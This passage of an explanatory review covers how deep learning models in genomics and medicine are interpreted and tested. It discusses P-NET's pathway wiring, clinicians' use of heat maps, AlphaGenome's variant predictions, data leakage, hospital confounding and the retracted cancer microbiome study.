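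A network may also miss a signal it could have used. In simulations with 10,000 samples, P-NET recovered about 80% of the genes that mattered only through their correlations with other genes. When Miller and colleagues added genes with strong effects of their own, the share fell to about 60%. With 1,000 samples, about as many as in the original study, making these correlations stronger generally didn't help P-NET. So a laboratory should not drop a candidate gene just because a visible network gave it a low score.

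### Do the pathways have to be real?

If a network needs its biological wiring to predict well, scrambling the wiring should make its predictions worse. Staiger, Cadot and colleagues tried this before deep networks became common, in *A critical evaluation of network and pathway based classifiers for outcome prediction* (2011). They tested three methods that predict how breast cancer patients will fare by combining the activity of related genes, for example by averaging it across a pathway. They trained each method on one of six datasets and tested it on another, for all 30 ordered pairs. None beat a simple classifier based on single genes. When they randomised the pathways and protein networks 25 times, the predictions were about as good as with the real ones.

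Developers of these methods had also reported that pathways give more stable gene lists. That advantage disappeared when Staiger and colleagues corrected for the number of genes, because longer lists overlap more by chance.

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, found much the same for deep networks. They compared 15 pathway-based models with equally sparse versions that had random connections, training each version 20 times. Twelve models did not differ significantly from their random versions, and in the other three the random version did better. The feature rankings were also similar. For two models, the correlations between the real and random versions' rankings were 0.40 and 0.56, and in a third, the two versions placed almost the same number of known tumour genes in their top 100.

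So having few connections may explain most of the benefit. When trained on a few hundred patients, a network with 71,000 weights is less likely to overfit than one with millions, whatever the connections represent. P-NET may be an exception. Selby and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which a randomly connected version of it clearly did worse.

If a network built from real pathways and one with random connections predict equally well, a biologist may reasonably prefer the first because its units are named after known biology. But good predictions are not evidence that a unit labeled "cell cycle" tracks the cell cycle, since the network would predict just as well if that unit received signals from arbitrary genes. A separate check is needed, such as whether the unit's output follows an independent measurement of how fast the cells divide.

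*Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration, Pathway Activity Inference* (2026) uses pathways to combine several kinds of molecular data from tumours. Higgins, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *PPI-Net connects molecular protein interactions to functional processes in disease*, first pass each gene's signal through a map of which proteins bind to each other, then through the Reactome hierarchy. The full model distinguished breast tumours from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two groups) of 0.93, compared with 0.87 without Reactome. But removing Reactome also removes several layers of the network, and neither of the two comparison models had randomised pathways, so the gain could come from the extra layers.

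*Disentangling Hyperedges through the Lens of Category Theory* (2025) reports a stability check in which the Natural-HNN model relied on much the same pathways in breast cancer under different training settings, while a competing model did not. This is encouraging, but P-NET's scores were reproducible even with shuffled labels, so a pathway that ranks first every time may simply be the best connected.

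### Experiments with clinicians

Doctors use explanations differently from biologists because they need to decide whether to trust the model for one particular patient. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help with that decision. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

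Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with it. In three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and in the other three from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also received heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray the model relied on. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

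| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps made a difference of 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one biased model's heat map for a patient without pneumonia. The model predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and the heat map clearly highlights bone, where age shows up as low density, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. To catch the error, they would have had to notice that the highlighted area was wrong for this disease and then distrust the prediction. A plot of predicted risk against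 age for a few hundred patients would have shown a jump at 80, which a heat map of one patient cannot show.

Heat maps also tend to be imprecise. On chest X-rays, seven common methods, including integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, located abnormalities less accurately overall than radiologists did. The best method's heat maps overlapped with expert outlines about 24% less than other radiologists' outlines did. It did worst on small or oddly shaped abnormalities. It is hard to tell whether the heat map or the network is at fault, because a network may recognise a disease from something outside the area a radiologist would mark.

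Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which 861 people, nearly all of them clinicians, evaluated explanations of medical images. The median study had ten participants. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, and three of those measured effects on diagnoses.

| Participants | Explanation | Result |
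|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans | Heat maps smoothed with SmoothGrad | Accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heat maps. The last step was not significant. |
| 45 emergency doctors using AI on the job | Heat maps | They did not change their diagnoses. |
| 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer | Increasing amounts of detail | More detail made the explanations harder to understand and lowered diagnostic agreement. |

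Clinicians generally like explanations. Of the 33 studies that directly measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. But more trust is only good if the model is right, and just six studies directly tested whether explanations protect against its mistakes. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to make clinicians question the model, for example by presenting contrasting arguments.

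### Explaining an insulin dose

All of these studies used images. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is a more relevant test of explanations that list measured features, as a gene list does. Its network recommends insulin doses from hospital records, and the explanation lists the ten most influential items, such as a recent blood sugar reading. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first without AI, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses.

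| | No AI | Dose only | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The explanation significantly improved accuracy compared with no AI, but not compared with the dose alone. Junior clinicians benefited most. All the clinicians went through the same cases in the same order, at least a week apart, so part of the improvement could be due to practice.

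He and colleagues then falsified the explanations in ten cases by shuffling which feature had which effect, without the clinicians' knowledge. The benefit, measured by combining accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially for the junior clinicians. The clinicians were evidently paying attention to the explanations but could not reliably tell good ones from bad ones.

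### When two methods disagree

He and colleagues also compared scoring methods on the insulin network. With integrated gradients, the score for kidney function did not vary significantly with the patient's kidney function. With SHAP, the score for age did not vary significantly with the patient's age. Both results conflict with medical knowledge, but they involve different features, so a doctor who saw only one method's scores would have had a different objection to the network depending on the method.

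Their solution was to add medical rules to the explanation. It estimates the contribution of each feature, and of pairs of features, by minimising

error in reproducing the network's output + Σₖ λₖ × (violation of rule k)

where λₖ sets how strictly rule k applies. One rule concerns how blood sugar and insulin act together. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had gone down and their blood sugar after lunch had gone up, yet the original explanation counted this as a reason to give less insulin. The rule reversed the sign. Three specialists compared explanations with and without the rules, and the share of items they judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

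They judged the explanations against medical knowledge, but the rules change the explanation without changing the doses the network recommends. If the network did treat high blood sugar as a reason to give less insulin, the doctor would need to know. Similarly, a rule that asthma must raise the risk of death could have hidden the pneumonia model's dangerous mistake of treating asthma as lowering that risk.

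Other ways to settle a disagreement between explanation methods are not much better. Elmarakeby and colleagues tried several gradient-based methods on P-NET and chose DeepLIFT. Researchers can also ask users. Of the 18 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that asked clinicians to compare methods, 14 found a clear preference. But people may prefer an explanation because it is easy to read or agrees with them. In one study of 27 ophthalmologists, how well they thought they understood the explanations often differed from how well they actually understood them.

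If integrated gradients and SHAP disagree about the importance of kidney function, it makes more sense to test the network directly, since it is available. An analyst can change the kidney function value in a few hundred patient records, keep the rest of each record realistic, and see how the recommended dose changes. This shows which explanation better describes the network's behavior. No scoring method can determine whether the network uses kidney function correctly, because that is a medical question.

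### An explanation worth testing

A biologist can act on an explanation that predicts the result of an experiment. For MDM4, the explanation might be that extra copies of the gene make metastasis more likely in tumours with intact TP53, so disabling MDM4 should slow cells from those tumours more than cells with mutated TP53. This explanation gives the direction of the effect, the group of patients it applies to and an intervention that could prove it wrong.

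P-NET could supply much of this if researchers used it for more than a ranking. They could switch off the MDM4 amplification input in every tumour that has it, and report the average change in predicted risk separately for tumours with intact and mutated TP53. They could repeat this in 50 retrained networks to see how much the result varies, and in networks trained on shuffled labels to see how large a change arises by chance. The results would still describe only the network, and neighbouring genes gained along with MDM4 could still distort its predictions, but a laboratory would know which cells to use and what result to expect.

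The laboratory could also check whether the scores are useful by disabling 20 high-scoring and 20 low-scoring genes, without telling the people who run the experiment which are which. If disabling the high-scoring genes slows the cancer cells no more often than disabling the low-scoring ones, the laboratory should choose its next genes some other way.

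## Networks that read DNA sequence

The two variants near MEIS1 in the restless legs study are hard to tell apart because few people inherit one without the other. Any method that compares people, whether a GWAS or a deep network, has this difficulty. Sequence-to-function models are networks that compare places in the genome instead. Each training example is a stretch of DNA, and the outcome is a laboratory measurement of what happens there in a particular kind of cell, such as how much RNA the cell makes from a gene or how open the DNA is to the proteins that control genes.

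Networks that read DNA sequence take its letters, known as bases, as input variables. A selected feature can be a single base, a short pattern of bases (a motif) or a variant in which one base replaces another.

To compare the two MEIS1 variants, an analyst could give the network the DNA around the gene with only one of the two letters changed, and then with only the other changed. It doesn't matter that few people carry either combination, because the network learned what DNA patterns do from similar patterns elsewhere in the genome. But the network predicts activity in cells, not restless legs, so researchers still need the GWAS to connect the region to the disease.

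Farooq, Atito and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer models in genomics*, trace the difference to two traditions in genomics. One treats DNA as text and searches it for patterns. The other turns variants into numbers and compares individuals, as in a GWAS, without using the sequence around each variant.

The best-known current example is Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, a network that takes in a million letters of DNA and predicts 5,930 kinds of measurement in human tissues and cells (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*). To test it, the researchers trained versions on three quarters of the human reference genome, the standard sequence geneticists use for comparison, and held out the rest.

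### Changing one letter at a time

In silico mutagenesis scores a base by changing it in the computer and running the network again:

score of base b at position i = f(sequence with b at position i) − f(original sequence)

For gene activity, AlphaGenome makes this comparison on a logarithmic scale. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* uses the log-fold change to score variants that might affect RHD, the gene responsible for Rh-positive blood. A score of zero means no predicted change, and a negative score means the new letter is predicted to lower the gene's activity.

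Each letter can be replaced by three others, so scanning a million letters requires three million predictions. At just under a second each, they take about a month on one fast chip. Analysts therefore usually scan a short window around a variant of interest. Avsec and colleagues did this for a variant that lowers the activity of the gene APOL4. The network correctly predicted the drop, and a scan of the surrounding 20 letters suggested that it happens because the variant breaks a pattern that probably marks where the cell cuts the RNA during splicing.

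A scan can give very different results before and after a mutation. Some patients with a form of leukaemia have a small insertion, 7,500 letters from the gene TAL1, that makes the gene too active. When Avsec and colleagues scanned the normal sequence, no change within 40 letters of the site had any predicted effect on TAL1. In the mutated sequence, changes to several letters did have a predicted effect, and those letters formed a binding site for the protein MYB, as earlier experiments had found. The scan also highlighted a second site, whose role is unknown.

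This applies the earlier ablation score to DNA sequence, so it can also miss two binding sites if either one alone is enough to keep a gene active.

Analysts use these networks to predict what happens when a DNA letter changes, but the networks never train on measurements of such changes because the reference genome has only one version of each position. AlphaGenome's developers partly addressed this by training a second network to reproduce the averaged predictions of many first-stage networks on randomly mutated DNA. Without the random mutations, the AUROC for predicting whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity was 0.06 lower. The second network's targets were still predictions rather than experimental measurements.

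### From letters to motifs

An attribution map contains a score for every base in a sequence. The scores can come from in silico mutagenesis or from the methods described earlier, such as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. High scores usually cluster in runs of roughly 6 to 20 bases, because transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, recognise short patterns.

A transcription factor tolerates some variation in its binding site, so biologists traditionally write a motif as a table with the probability of each letter at each position. The table is easy to read, but Farooq and colleagues point out that it has a fixed length and treats the positions as independent. A network can learn that a site works only next to another one, or only at a certain distance from it.

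Analysts commonly use a program called TF-MoDISco to turn these maps into motifs. It cuts the high-scoring stretches out of thousands of maps, groups the similar ones, lines them up and averages each group. The result is a list of perhaps a few dozen motifs, which a biologist can compare with databases of known binding sites. This is a form of feature selection, but unlike a knockoff analysis, it provides no error rate for the list, and the list depends on which network produced the maps.

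### Equally accurate networks, different maps

*Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, by Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues, examines how much interpretations depend on the network. They used 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters each. Positive sequences contained three to five planted motifs from a core set, and negative ones contained other motifs. They trained 390 networks that differed in design, random starting weights and techniques to prevent overfitting. Of these, 327 reached an AUROC of at least 0.97.

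Because the researchers had planted the motifs, they could measure the quality of each network's maps by dividing the average score inside the motifs by the average of the ten highest scores outside them. This ratio varied widely and did not correlate with accuracy. Choosing the network with the best test result, as most researchers do, therefore did not ensure a good map.

Majdandzic and colleagues suspect that overfitting gives irrelevant letters in a DNA sequence high attribution scores. A flexible network can fit noise in the training data and still classify new sequences correctly. But the attribution score depends on how the output changes right around one sequence, so the fitted noise distorts the score even when the classification is correct.

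With real data, nobody knows the true motifs, so they proposed measuring consistency instead. Real motifs should recur from one sequence to the next, while noise should not. One of their two measures takes the highest-scoring 10% of positions in each map and counts the six-letter words found there. It then computes

Σ p(w) × log( p(w) / q(w) )

where p(w) is the frequency of word w at the high-scoring positions and q(w) is its frequency in all the sequences. There are 4,096 possible six-letter words. If a word makes up one in 4,096 of all words but one in 100 of the high-scoring ones, it is about 41 times too common and raises the total. If the high scores fall at random, p and q are nearly the same and the total is close to zero.

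On the artificial data, networks with higher consistency tended to have better maps, though the relationship was loose. Majdandzic and colleagues then applied the measure to 26 existing networks that predict how open the DNA is in 15 human cell lines. The most accurate network did not have the most consistent maps. The consistent maps appeared to show known motifs more clearly, but the researchers could judge this only by eye.

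Consistency is useful for choosing between accurate networks, but Majdandzic and colleagues acknowledge that a network that learned three motifs well would score higher than one that learned 30. Errors can also be consistent. For example, if a laboratory enzyme tends to cut DNA at certain letters, those letters will recur across maps.

In the *Nature Genetics* review *Toward generalizable and interpretable AI in regulatory genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that, across the field, high accuracy on held-out data does not reliably bring consistent insight into mechanisms, because a model's behaviour also depends on its architecture, training data and the task its developers set. They recommend alternating between models and experiments. Researchers would perturb selected sites in the laboratory, compare the results with the model's predictions, and retrain the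 model on the experimental results.

### Where in the region a motif acts

An ordinary attribution map gives each base one score for its effect on the whole region. McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026), in *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, argue that this hides too much. Their method, PISA (pairwise influence by sequence attribution), works on networks that make a separate prediction for every position. It computes

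P(i → j) = the Shapley value of input base i for the output at position j

for every pair of positions. The scores form a grid, in which a column shows everywhere that one base has an effect.

If a motif lowers the signal by 10 in the middle of a region and raises it by 5 on either side, its total effect is zero, so an ordinary map gives it no score. McAnany and colleagues found such a case near a fruit fly gene, where a repeated CA pattern makes the DNA less open at its centre and slightly more open around it. The usual score for total signal was flat there. When they used a computer to replace 712 of these repeats with random letters, the predicted dip disappeared but the total signal barely changed.

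The grid also shows how far a motif's influence reaches. In mouse stem cells, the binding site shared by the proteins Oct4 and Sox2 affected predicted binding across about 150 letters, while sites for the protein Nanog had only a local effect. This fits with biologists' existing knowledge that Oct4 and Sox2 can open tightly packed DNA, while Nanog needs other proteins to open it first. An ordinary map would mark both sites as important without showing this difference in reach.

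PISA may be most valuable for finding laboratory artefacts. One common technique for measuring open DNA uses an enzyme that prefers to cut at certain letters. That preference appears as a diagonal band in the grid, because it affects the reading only where the enzyme cuts. In one fruit fly region, the band was stronger than the effects of three real binding sites. The band disappeared once the researchers trained one network on the enzyme's preference and a second on the signal that remained.

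Most of these checks test whether the explanation matches the network's behavior. Removing 712 repeats on a computer shows that the model relies on them, but cells might respond differently. McAnany and colleagues went further with another model, which predicts how DNA winds around protein spools. They used it to design sequences with a different winding arrangement and confirmed some of the designs in the laboratory.

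### Looking inside Evo 2

Unlike AlphaGenome, which learns from laboratory measurements, genome language models learn from DNA alone, by predicting missing letters or the next letter. Evo 2, one of the largest, was trained on DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other forms of life. It has no output for "gene activity in liver cells" that an analyst could trace back to bases, so some researchers look for meaningful patterns in its middle layers.

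Single units in those layers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to pull these apart. It is a small network that learns to rewrite the layer's numbers h, at each position in the DNA, as a combination of a few patterns from a long list:

a = keep the k largest of (W h + c), set the rest to zero

ĥ = V a + b

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make ĥ as close to h as possible. The list a is several times longer than h, but only a few of its entries are nonzero at any position, so each entry may represent one thing. Interpretability researchers call these entries "features", but "latents" is less confusing because they are patterns inside the network, not measured variables.

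In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) compared where each latent was active with annotations of the genome. Some latents matched the boundaries of the segments that cells keep during splicing. Another latent was active on viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. It was also active on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a form of immune memory, which suggests that it tracks something more general than one kind of site.

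Such a match is a good reason to look closer, but it has the same weakness as a pathway name in P-NET. A latent that is active at splicing boundaries may also be active in places nobody has annotated. The network also may not use the latent for its predictions, which researchers can test by switching it off and checking whether the predictions change. A second autoencoder could split the same layer into different patterns, because each one starts from random weights. For a geneticist with 50 candidate variants, latents are mostly a source of ideas about what a variant might disrupt.

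### Predictions against experiments

Three kinds of experiment can test a variant that a network has selected, and AlphaGenome's record differs between them.

A reporter assay places short pieces of DNA next to a gene whose activity is easy to measure, and compares versions that differ by one letter. On a standard set of such experiments, AlphaGenome's predictions of open DNA in the matching cell type correlated at 0.57 with the measured effects. Fitting a lasso to its predictions for all cell types and several kinds of measurement raised the correlation to 0.65.

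An independent test on variants linked to severe COVID-19 was much less favourable to AlphaGenome. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* tested 166 variants in active stretches of DNA with a reporter assay in lung cells. The rule for flagging a variant was lenient, since AlphaGenome only had to predict a large change in any one of many measurements. It flagged 18 of the 29 variants that altered the reporter's activity, but also 64 of the 137 that did not. Only 22% of the flagged variants altered activity, compared with 17.5% for picking at random, and a difference this small could be due to chance. AlphaGenome's predictions of gene activity separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.52.

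Reporter assays are an imperfect check because they test DNA outside its normal chromosomal surroundings. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues make this point in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* and add that editing DNA in place is feasible for only a limited number of sites and cell types.

A related technique, CRISPR interference, silences a chosen stretch of DNA in living cells without changing its letters, and can show which gene a distant control region, or enhancer, acts on. On a large collection of these experiments, AlphaGenome matched enhancers to their genes about as well as a model built specifically for the task, although it had not been trained on the experiments. It still underestimated the effects of very distant enhancers, and Avsec and colleagues describe predicting effects from more than 100,000 letters away as an unsolved problem.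 The obesity variant in FTO acts over roughly 500,000 letters.

The largest tests use expression studies, which measure gene activity in many people and find variants associated with it. The table compares AlphaGenome with Borzoi, the best earlier model of this kind, on variants from one such study, which covered 49 human tissues.

| Task | AlphaGenome | Borzoi |
|---|---|---|
| Does the variant raise or lower activity? (AUROC) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
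| Size and direction of the effect (rank correlation) | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Share of variants recovered when 90% of predicted directions are right | 41% | 19% |
| Is the variant causal? (AUROC, after training a random forest on the scores) | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The last row matters most for feature selection, and it shows the smallest improvement. Without the random forest, AlphaGenome's AUROC for telling causal variants from others at a similar distance from the gene was 0.68, about the same as Borzoi's. AlphaGenome also predicted the direction of effects much better than their size. When the researchers ignored direction, the rank correlation between predicted and observed effects fell to 0.10. All of these variants had real effects, which makes ranking them harder, but a laboratory should still be wary of choosing a variant because it has the largest predicted effect.

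These tests aren't fully independent of the problem that sequence networks are supposed to solve, because the "causal" variants come from fine-mapping, which itself relies on comparing people. If fine-mapping picks the wrong one of two neighbouring variants and the network picks the right one, the test counts the network's correct choice as an error.

### Differences between people

In 2023, two studies found that the models of the time often failed to predict how gene activity differs between people. Huang, Shuai and colleagues, in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, and Sasse, Ng and colleagues, in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA sequence highlights shortcomings*, gave the models the DNA of several hundred people and compared the predicted activity of each gene with the measured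 activity. For many genes the predictions were useless, and for a substantial number the people with the highest predicted activity tended to have the lowest measured activity.

The same models were good at predicting which of two genes is more active. This is easier than predicting differences between people, because two genes can have completely different control regions, while two people usually differ at only a few DNA letters near any one gene. If a single common variant accounts for most of the predicted difference between people, getting the direction of its effect wrong reverses their predicted ranking. Training on one reference genome teaches a network little about how such variants affect gene activity.

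The direction scores in the table suggest that newer models have improved, at least for one variant at a time. Avsec and colleagues had not tested AlphaGenome on personal genomes when they published it, and they call this a known weakness of such models. Scientific American also cautions that AlphaGenome's results cannot easily be applied to individuals. Avsec and colleagues add that the model had trouble predicting effects specific to one cell type, that its training data focused on protein-coding genes, and that it predicts molecular changes, which are only one step on the way to a disease. They also say that estimates of the model's certainty would help users interpret its predictions.

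### AlphaGenome 2

Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome 2 on 11 November 2026, mainly to improve predictions for specific cell types. The first model predicted thousands of measurements at once from the same internal description of the DNA. AlphaGenome 2 also takes a tissue, cell type or cell state as input and predicts only for that one. According to PyTorchKR's *AlphaGenome 2 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the technical report, adding this input only in the last layers hardly helped. Most of the gain came from adding it early, which lets the network process the same DNA differently for a heart cell and an immune cell.

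The network's training data include measurements from single cells and whole tissues. A researcher can describe a new cell state by supplying the gene activity of up to 256 cells, without retraining the network.

Gayoso and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 2 doubled the recall of causal variants in single-cell expression studies at a precision of 90%. Newzroom dot Africa's *DeepMind says new AlphaGenome 2 predicts how single-letter DNA changes matter* (2026) reports that, in 28 types of immune cell, the new model found 30% of the causal variants, compared with 16% for the first AlphaGenome after extra training on single-cell data. The new model also identified the direction of 43% of the effects, up from 23%.

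A precision of 90% means that 10% of the selected variants were false, but unlike a 10% FDR from knockoffs, this figure depends on the mix of causal and non-causal variants in the test. Suppose a test has 100 of each. Finding 30 of the causal variants at 90% precision means also selecting about three non-causal ones. A GWAS region can easily hold 20 non-causal variants for every causal one. At that ratio, with 100 causal variants and 2,000 others, the same threshold would select 30 causal variants and about 67 false ones, so only 31% of the selected variants would be causal. A laboratory should therefore estimate how many of its own candidates are likely to be causal before applying the threshold to them.

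AlphaGenome 2 also reproduced a published finding that a variant linked to inflammatory bowel disease raises the activity of the gene ETS2 in immune cells of the gut. This is encouraging, but researchers already knew the answer. Fixing a list of new variants in advance and then editing them in the relevant cells would be a harder test.

Newzroom dot Africa points out that the public documentation does not specify how much of the training data came from people of African ancestry. This is probably a smaller problem than it would be for a GWAS, because the network learns from the sequence and not from which variants people inherit together. The first AlphaGenome's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the measured effects of variants that affect how open the DNA is in people of African ancestry. But that test covered one kind of measurement in one cell line, so it provides little evidence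 of how well the new model predicts gene activity in the hundreds of cell types it covers.

No one has validated AlphaGenome 2 for clinical use, and its terms restrict it to research. Academic researchers can run it for free through an online service, so they can change a DNA letter and see how the prediction changes. PyTorchKR reports that the code and weights are due only after formal publication. Until then, outsiders can't examine the model's internal layers or retrain it to check whether it selects the same variants again.

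## How a feature list can pass a flawed test

Researchers usually defend a feature list by showing that a model using it predicts well on held-out patients and that the listed genes make biological sense. But genes picked from a table of random numbers can appear to predict well, and an untrained network can produce a list that makes biological sense.

### Choosing the genes before the test

Suppose a study has 50 people with a disease, 50 without it, and 20,000 "genes" whose values are random numbers. An analyst keeps the 20 genes that differ most between the groups, then tests them with ten-fold cross-validation, training a model on 90 people at a time and predicting which of the other ten have the disease. The model adds up the values of the genes that are higher in people with the disease and subtracts the values of those that are lower.

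With 20,000 genes to choose from, chance alone makes each of the top 20 differ between the groups by about 0.7 standard deviations. Combined into one score, they separate the groups by about 3.2 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.99. Cross-validation barely lowers this figure, because the data used to choose the genes already included the ten people in each test group. In new people, the same score would have an AUROC of about 0.5.

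This is a form of leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model or the choice of features before the test. To prevent it, the analyst has to choose the 20 genes again in every round, using only the 90 people in the training group. The AUROC then falls to about 0.5, as it should.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed that this error affected some early results in cancer research. Other teams had reported that a few genes were enough to classify tumours with almost no mistakes, but they had chosen those genes using samples that were also in the test. When Ambroise and McLachlan selected the genes within cross-validation on two published datasets, the error rate was no longer zero.

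Four years later, *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques for classification* (2006) still found the error in "a fairly large number of publications" and cited nine. It also describes a milder version, in which the analyst builds several lists from the training patients but uses the test patients to choose between them. Deep networks create many chances to make this mistake, because the analyst has to choose the penalty, the length of the list and when to stop training.

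The problem extends beyond genetics. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers that checked machine-learning studies for errors across 17 fields. All 22 found leakage, affecting 294 studies in total. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a lower bound because most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code. The collection was not a systematic sample, so it cannot show what share of studies have leakage. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment* (2025), a review of cancer biomarkers, adds that most demonstrations of leakage come from research on methods, not from trials that follow new patients.

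Some leaks are obvious from a feature list. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure. A doctor who read the list would spot the mistake. But nobody can tell from a list of 20 genes whether the analyst chose them before or after setting the test patients aside, so the code for the whole selection has to be public too. Kapoor and Narayanan also want researchers to answer 21 questions about possible leaks when they report a model.

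It is a mistake to choose genes using all the patients and then use the same patients to measure how well those genes predict. Choosing genes using all the patients is not a mistake in itself. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and knockoffs both do so, and they estimate the error rate without a test set.

### Recognising the hospital

Even a separate test set can give false assurance if it shares a hidden pattern with the training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The labels marked pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking the images by hospital alone therefore predicted pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.861.

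Another network could identify the hospital in more than 99.9% of images from these two sites. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark the left or right side helped, but the network could also identify the hospital from most individual regions of a typical NIH image. The images could differ because of the scanners or the way each hospital compresses its files.

The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. Much of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart, since the AUROC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The 0.931 was therefore not a good measure of how well the network could detect pneumonia, and the drop to 0.815 doesn't by itself show that the network worked less well in Indiana. The Indiana figure is also imprecise, because only 39 of those images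 showed pneumonia.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the pneumonia rate at 5% in every group but varied each hospital's share of the cases.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC, same hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
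| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the networks appeared to do better but did worse in Indiana. Statisticians call this confounding. The hospital is linked to both the image and the disease, so a network can use signs of the hospital in the image to predict the disease.

Using data from a single hospital does not necessarily solve the problem. A network could tell images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards, where pneumonia was more common, with 100% accuracy. Zech and colleagues found the reason only by looking through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored one set of images with inverted colours.

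Batches can cause the same problem in gene studies that scanners cause in imaging studies. Samples that a laboratory processes together in a batch share chemicals, machine settings and storage time, all of which can shift the readings for thousands of genes. An analyst can compare patients with controls within each batch if every batch includes both. But if all the patients are in one batch and all the controls are in another, no analysis of those data can separate the effects of the disease from those of the batch.

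In genetic studies, ancestry can have the same effect. Suppose that 60% of one population and 20% of another carry a variant that has no effect on disease risk, and that the first population supplies 80% of the patients but only 20% of the controls. Then 52% of the patients carry the variant, compared with 28% of the controls. A network given half a million variants could probably infer ancestry from thousands of such differences. Adding measures of ancestry as inputs, as Kassani and colleagues did, helps, but the network can still rely on variants that carry the same information.

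### Bacteria that were not in the tumours

In 2020, Poore and others reported in *Nature* that most types of cancer have their own mix of bacteria and viruses. They searched 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) for microbial DNA, and most of their models identified the type of cancer with an accuracy of 95% to 100%. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024.

The feature lists first made critics suspicious. The original team had posted online the 25 genera (groups of related species) most important to its models. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, noticed that many made no sense in human disease. Some were known only from extreme environments, the ocean or plants. Gihawi and colleagues did not treat this as proof of an error, but they could check because the underlying counts were also public.

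Gihawi and colleagues found that most of the "bacterial" DNA was human. Poore and others had started with DNA fragments that software had failed to match to the human genome, but this matching missed more than a million human fragments in the average sample. Poore and others then compared the fragments with a database of microbial genomes, many of them unfinished drafts that contained stretches of mislabelled human DNA. Since the database did not include the human genome itself, human fragments matched the contaminated drafts. In one bladder tumour, the original study counted 327,985 fragments from *Streptococcus*, while Gihawi and colleagues found one.

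A further error explains why the models were so accurate. Poore and others had normalised the counts to remove differences between laboratories, and this step somehow gave many cancer types their own characteristic values. Only one of the 17,625 samples contained any DNA labelled as *Hepandensovirus*, a genus of viruses, and that sample had two fragments. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenal cancers had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low. *Hepandensovirus* became the most important feature in a model for recognising adrenal cancer.

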